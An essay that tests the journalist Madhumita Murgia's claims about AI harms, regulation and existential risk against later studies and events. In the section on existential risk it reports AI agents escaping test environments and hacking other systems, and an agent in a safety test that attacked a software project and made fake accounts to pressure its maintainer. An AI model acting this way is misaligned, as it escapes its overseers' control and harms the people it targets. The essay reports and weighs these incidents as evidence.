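In 2018 the Argentine province of Salta and Microsoft presented a system to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. The governor said on television that it could identify, five or six years ahead, girls who were "86 per cent predestined" to become pregnant. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) reports that officials collected data on girls and young women aged 10 to 19, including their ethnicity, disability and whether the house had hot water in the bathroom. They collected no data on boys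 or men, or on contraception, sex education or sexual violence.

A University of Buenos Aires laboratory found that the developers had tested the model on data they had used to train it, so the advertised accuracy is weak evidence of how it would perform on new cases. The laboratory also thought the data could not show whether a girl would become pregnant in future. Eticas Foundation reports a false-positive rate of 15 per cent, but the reliability of that figure depends on the test used to produce it.

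The World Wide Web Foundation, which campaigned for open access to the internet, urged the ministry in 2018 to document the system's effects, but the ministry did not. So there is no good evidence of whether the system prevented any pregnancies or whether the girls it flagged got useful help, and it is unclear whether it still runs. Murgia used Salta as an example of officials expecting a computer to solve a social problem, and the technical criticism supports her.

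### Pay set by algorithm

Murgia's courier was Armin Samii, a software engineer in Pittsburgh who delivered for Uber Eats. He noticed that the app had paid him for a much shorter trip than he had cycled, so he built UberCheats, a browser extension that let couriers compare the distance Uber had paid for with the actual distance. Murgia told Vieira that nobody found out whether the underpayments were mistakes or deliberate.

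Reuben Binns of Oxford and colleagues have since made a similar check on a much larger scale, working with Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps drivers obtain their data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new form of dynamic pricing in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent. Drivers' average hourly earnings before costs, adjusted for inflation, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

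The drivers had volunteered their data, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the algorithm's effect from other changes, such as a growing number of drivers. They were also taxi drivers, not food couriers. But the study is much better evidence than one cyclist's receipts. It also supports Murgia's complaint that workers had no way to see how the company set their pay, because the drivers needed data protection law and a team of academics to find out.

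The EU's Platform Work Directive requires companies to tell workers which automated systems affect their pay and what the main factors are. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review. The directive also makes it easier for workers to claim employee status, but it sets no rate of pay. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so it is too early to look for results. It would not help Samii in Pittsburgh or the British drivers.

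### Deepfakes

Murgia attributed her 98 per cent figure only to "research", but it and her 99 per cent figure match those in *2023 State of Deepfakes*, published by Home Security Heroes, a website about online security. The site counted 95,820 deepfake videos online. Its figures covered videos researchers could find, many of them on pornography sites, so they left out most still images and anything in private chats. The 98 per cent figure is still plausible for public videos, since the company Deeptrace had put it at 96 per cent in 2019.

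Murgia added that most victims were ordinary women, but in the same source, 94 per cent of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment. She may still have been right about deepfakes as a whole, since men who make fake nudes of colleagues or classmates often share them privately, where nobody can count them. The women she interviewed took anti-anxiety medication or changed their hair for fear that someone would recognise them.

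The abuse grew sharply after the book came out. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The count includes images of people in swimwear and underwear, and the group did not establish how many of the people shown had consented. Even so, one company had made a niche form of abuse available to any user, who could do it in public with a one-sentence request. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations,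 and X restricted the feature.

Murgia said in 2024 that sexual deepfake abuse was legal in most of the world, but several governments have begun to outlaw it. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent became a specific offence in England and Wales in January 2024. Parliament made creating one an offence in June 2025, but the government did not bring that offence into force until February 2026, after the Grok scandal. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish such images, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing them by June 2027.

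She also told Vieira that discussion of deepfakes centred on democracy and elections, and that this dampened attention to women's issues. The legislation gives this limited support. California passed laws against both political and sexual deepfakes in October 2019, and Congress eventually legislated on intimate images while bills on election deepfakes stalled. Lawmakers can also neglect an issue without being distracted from it, as the eight-month wait for the British offence suggests. Murgia may well have been right about news coverage in 2023, which could be checked by counting articles from that year.

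### Medicine

The tuberculosis app that Ashita Singh was trying out in rural Maharashtra came from the Indian company Qure.ai. The software gives each X-ray a score, and health workers send people above a chosen score for a laboratory test. Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues (2021) compared five such products with radiologists on X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, and all five did better than the radiologists. Set to catch 90 per cent of cases, Qure.ai's software cleared about 74 per cent of people without the disease.

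Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and ten of them have tuberculosis. With those error rates, the software detects nine of the ten and also flags about 257 healthy people for a further test. That is worthwhile where the alternative is no screening, provided the clinic can do the 266 laboratory tests. But the study only compared readings of X-rays. It did not follow patients to see whether more of them got treatment and survived, as Singh hoped they would.

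AI for breast screening has been tested in much better trials. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI scored each scan and sent most low-risk ones to a single radiologist. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do in the AI group. False-positive rates were almost equal, at 1.5 and 1.4 per cent. Results published in January 2026 covered cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often more dangerous. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which showed that the AI system was no worse but not that it was better. In a German study of more than 460,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The study was not randomised,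 because radiologists chose when to use the software.

Neither study used Mia, which Murgia told Vieira was "as good as the best radiologist in the country". In Aberdeen, Mia helped doctors find 11 cancers they would otherwise have missed among 10,889 women. All of these studies tested radiologists working with AI, and none compared the software with the country's best radiologist. They therefore support the more modest claim Murgia made in the same interview, that AI can help doctors do more.

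Murgia's worry that doctors would rely too much on AI has some support. Doctors at four Polish clinics found growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI. Once they had got used to it, they found growths in 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The drop was large, but the study was observational and other things may have changed.

The two-class system of care that Murgia described to Hendrix has not clearly appeared. Swedish women in the AI group usually had one radiologist read their scans instead of two, and they did at least as well. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted software in place of a human reader of X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. The software matters most in places with few radiologists. A patient there may well have only a machine read the X-ray, while a woman in Sweden still gets a doctor, but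 Singh's patients had no radiologist to begin with.

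## Was Murgia right about what AI could do and about existential risk?

Murgia underestimated how capable AI would soon become. Most of *Code Dependent* still holds up, but this mistake weakens her argument about existential risk, because she thought that danger was far off.

### Statistics and reasoning

Murgia's definition of AI as "complex statistical software" describes fairly well how a language model works. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. Asked to multiply 17 by 24, a model might give "408" a probability of 0.95. This is a statistical prediction whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out, so finding out what a model can do requires testing it.

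Murgia also told her New Delhi audience that AI was "neither artificial, nor intelligent", a line the researcher Kate Crawford had used in 2021. ThePrint's reporter added that human intelligence, including the ability to reason, is "entirely missing" from AI, which may be a loose paraphrase of Murgia. In *Exploring The Human Stories Behind AI*, a July 2024 podcast by Patel and Murgia, she called AI a good starting point that was "never going to be as good as the best of us", because it lacked the "human reasoning and creativity" of a good journalist or consultant. Later in the conversation she said more cautiously that she didn't see the AI of the time doing such work, but that AI might one day.

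Evidence against the claim about reasoning appeared that same month, when Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. FrontierMath, a set of problems run by the research group Epoch AI, is a much harder test. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Two months later, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. No proof had existed before, so no model could have memorised one.

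One can still insist that only a conscious being reasons, but then no result of any kind could count against the claim.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different objection when Murgia interviewed him for the FT in 2023. He disliked applying words such as "learn", "understand" and "know" to chatbots, because they encourage people to see sentience where there is none, and suggested calling the technology "applied statistics" (quoted in Gruber 2023), which is close to Murgia's own definition. The mathematics doesn't refute his objection, since a system's ability to produce a proof is no evidence that it feels anything.

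Murgia's remark to Hendrix that these systems are "never going to be perfect" is better supported. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. But when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86 per cent. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text.

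For the people in her book, such errors matter more than theorems. If a city used a system that was wrong 2 per cent of the time to decide 10,000 benefit claims, 200 people would get a wrong decision and need somebody to appeal to. (The 2 per cent is only an illustration. A test built from past failures cannot tell a city how often a model would fail on its own claims.)

Her remark about the best journalists is harder to test, because software can check a proof but there is no similar check for a good column. A scoop also often depends on persuading someone to talk.

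### Regulation, the race and the giants

Murgia's prediction to Esquire in June 2024 that regulation would come was hardly a forecast for Europe, because EU governments had given the AI Act final approval a month earlier. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers under the Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to a report in The Next Web that month.

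Most binding US rules on powerful models have come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December.

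Regulation did come, but much of it is not the kind Murgia had in mind. She told Esquire that rules were needed because AI would affect people's health, jobs, mortgages and chances of going to jail. The new state laws are mainly about catastrophes that the most powerful models might cause. Colorado did pass a law in May 2024 against discrimination by automated systems that make important decisions about people, but then postponed its start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for such systems by up to 16 months. The White House accord is close to the self-regulation that Murgia thought inadequate.

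When Murgia told Hendrix about a race, she was describing 2024 more than forecasting. She said that ChatGPT had set the big technology companies racing each other, that this had grown into a contest between the United States and China, and that with so much money at stake it was hard for anyone to go slowly. Her description is still fair. IBTimes UK's *'The Last AI Built by Humans'* (2026) describes Chinese researchers' five-stage plan for reaching AI that improves itself, although a shortage of computing power stands in their way.

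Companies have still sometimes held back models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). But OpenAI released its successor by mid-November, so the delay was short.

Murgia's third point concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. She told Esquire it was unclear how anyone could compete in making them without the money, infrastructure and data of three or four companies. Anthropic's rise supports her point about what competing would require. Anthropic is younger than OpenAI, and by November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 first, but the company took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google and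 relies on their data centres. In its securities filing that month, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing.

Chinese companies are a better counterexample. DeepSeek was funded by a hedge fund and said the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now Chinese and only some months behind the leaders. Companies have been able to follow closely without the American giants' backing, but none has yet taken the lead without it.

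Murgia expected more competition among companies building products on top of the models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, seems less sure that those companies are safe. In June 2026 he warned of an economy in which "a few models eat everything they see" (IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* (2026)). Microsoft sells both models and products, so he has an interest in the outcome.

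Murgia later predicted, in the Financial Times' *Forecasting the world in 2025*, that there would be usable AI agents in 2025, software that carries out digital tasks such as filling in forms or ordering groceries. OpenAI released one in January 2025. A year after her prediction, the Financial Times' *Forecasting the world in 2026* (2025) admitted that seven of the 20 forecasts for 2025 had been wrong and named six, none of them hers. The seventh was almost certainly the forecast that Israel and the United States would not strike Iran's nuclear plants. Both countries did so in June 2025.

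Her forecast was modest because it covered only whether companies would offer agents, not how well the agents would work. People in the industry had been bolder. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce in 2025, which had not happened by January 2026.

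### A "far future"

Murgia made her fullest argument about existential risk to Hendrix. She said the people who create AI are optimistic and often don't see the harm it already does. They tend to look past messy human problems, so "we're having a conversation about a far future where AI might wipe out humanity", which in her view is more comfortable than asking how AI is failing today, whom it harms and who is accountable. She proposed bringing in more people, including sociologists, philosophers, teachers and doctors.

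She had covered existential risk at length and did not say it was imaginary. In November 2023 she and John Thornhill presented *Superintelligent AI*, a five-part series of the FT podcast Tech Tonic on whether AI more intelligent than people could threaten humanity. The first episode featured Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who was worried, Yann LeCun of Meta, who was not, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been raising the alarm for more than two decades. The second was about why companies that fear such machines build them, and its guests included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the linguist Emily Bender. A later episode traced some of the industry's ambitions to the Extropians, a group of futurists from the early 1990s whose influence worried Timnit Gebru and others.

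Murgia claims that the existential danger from AI is distant and that discussing it crowds out other problems, and she judges that those problems should come first.

The claim about distance was already doubtful when she made it. Bengio had written in August 2023 that superhuman AI was probably 5 to 20 years away. Many forecasts have since become much shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez in September 2025 that AI able to match people generally could arrive by 2029. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November, reports unanimous agreement that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Others expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil, debating on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that month, gave a median estimate of 2040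 for full automation, which is still within the working lives of most people in Murgia's book.

These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, and a separate argument is needed to show that it could cause extinction. In RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people could not control AI that exceeded human intelligence, and that its unintended effects could be catastrophic. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Quits* (2026). His resignation is good evidence that he is sincerely afraid, but it adds little to the argument that AI could cause extinction.

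The incidents of 2026 are better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent attacked a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Before the institute published its account, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had called Anthropic's powerful Mythos model a "warning shot" that showed how unprepared businesses and governments were (Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026)).

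None of this shows that extinction is likely. The British test ran with some safeguards switched off, and the institute says that no harm resulted. For AI to kill everyone, developers would have to build systems more capable than people, those systems would have to pursue aims their makers did not intend, people would have to fail to stop them, and the result would have to be extinction rather than a lesser disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then about 6 per cent. If the incidents made someone certain of the second step, their estimate would rise only to 12.5 per cent, because the other three steps would still be uncertain.

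They do make "far future" a poor description, because the early steps are no longer hypothetical. They also blur Murgia's distinction, since an agent that breaks into someone's computer is doing harm now.

### Whether one fear crowds out the other

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about distraction directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others headlines about its immediate harms and others headlines about its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks.

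The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were already much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments had so many participants that they would probably have detected any large drop in worry about immediate harms.

But Murgia was talking mainly about the people who create the technology, and about a public conversation that lasts for years. Reading a few headlines doesn't reproduce that well. Survey respondents can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time and a company has a limited budget.

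Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think speculation about extinction gets in the way of regulating present harms. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. This is useful criticism of the papers, but they didn't measure whether lawmakers neglected present harms because of such speculation. They searched in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed work, which left out much of the technical research on AI safety.

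Some of their political history is also doubtful. They name the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance among those whose ties helped make existential risk central to American policymaking. But Andreessen has attacked the idea for years, and Vance opened a speech in Paris in February 2025 by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Lawmakers in Colorado and Brussels delayed rules on everyday decisions after businesses complained about the cost, while rules on catastrophic risk went ahead elsewhere. The complaints are a simpler explanation for the delays than distraction by catastrophic risk, so the delays are only weak support for Murgia. Fear of catastrophe has sometimes helped her cause. She told Hendrix that the world needed a better science of auditing AI and that Britain and the United States had begun to work on one. Both governments had set up institutes to test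 AI around the time of the Bletchley summit, largely because of worries about the most powerful models.

Her journalism also suggests that one person can cover both problems, though since the book she seems to have written more about products and companies. She told Patel in July 2024 that for the rest of that year and into the next she wanted to look at how industries were applying AI, and that she was working on robotics. Her forecast on agents fits this plan. In 2026 she was a guest on a Tech Tonic series about the rivalry between the leading AI companies, in an episode on Google DeepMind's attempt to catch up. This change of subject probably reflects what FT readers wanted to know, and is not evidence that she changed her mind about which harms matter most.

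### Which problem comes first

The case for putting extinction first rests on the size of the loss. If there were a 1 per cent chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, not counting people who would otherwise have been born later. Extinction would also leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas a city can apologise to a family and scrap its list. Developers do not yet know how to give AI the values they want, and Kokotajlo thinks competition between the United States and China makes that problem more urgent by speeding everyone up. Murgia had described the same race to Hendrix, so she had already accepted part of Kokotajlo's case.

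The argument's weak point is that nobody can measure the 1 per cent risk. If the true figure were a thousand times smaller, the expected number of deaths would be 80,000. It is also unclear how much any given law or research project would reduce the risk.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources. Part of its case is now badly out of date. In July 2025, it cited evidence that progress had slowed. The best model that month solved 5 per cent of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

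Bareis and colleagues offer a reason that depends less on timing. They would focus on how AI is built into society, including who owns the infrastructure and who depends on it, because any future with AI will grow out of those arrangements. Murgia came close to this view at the end of her book, where a rabbi at the Vatican told her that power had corrupted religious leaders. She told Hendrix that she saw the same danger in a powerful technology built by very few people. Spreading that power more widely might help a courier in Pittsburgh and also make a catastrophe less likely, but it could add competitors and make the AI race harder to slow.

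Murgia can no longer justify putting present harms first by arguing that existential risk is remote. Her own reporting supports a better reason, which is that we can identify some present harms and their remedies without forecasting. For example, the people on the Amsterdam lists had no formal right of appeal, and we know what it would take to give them one.
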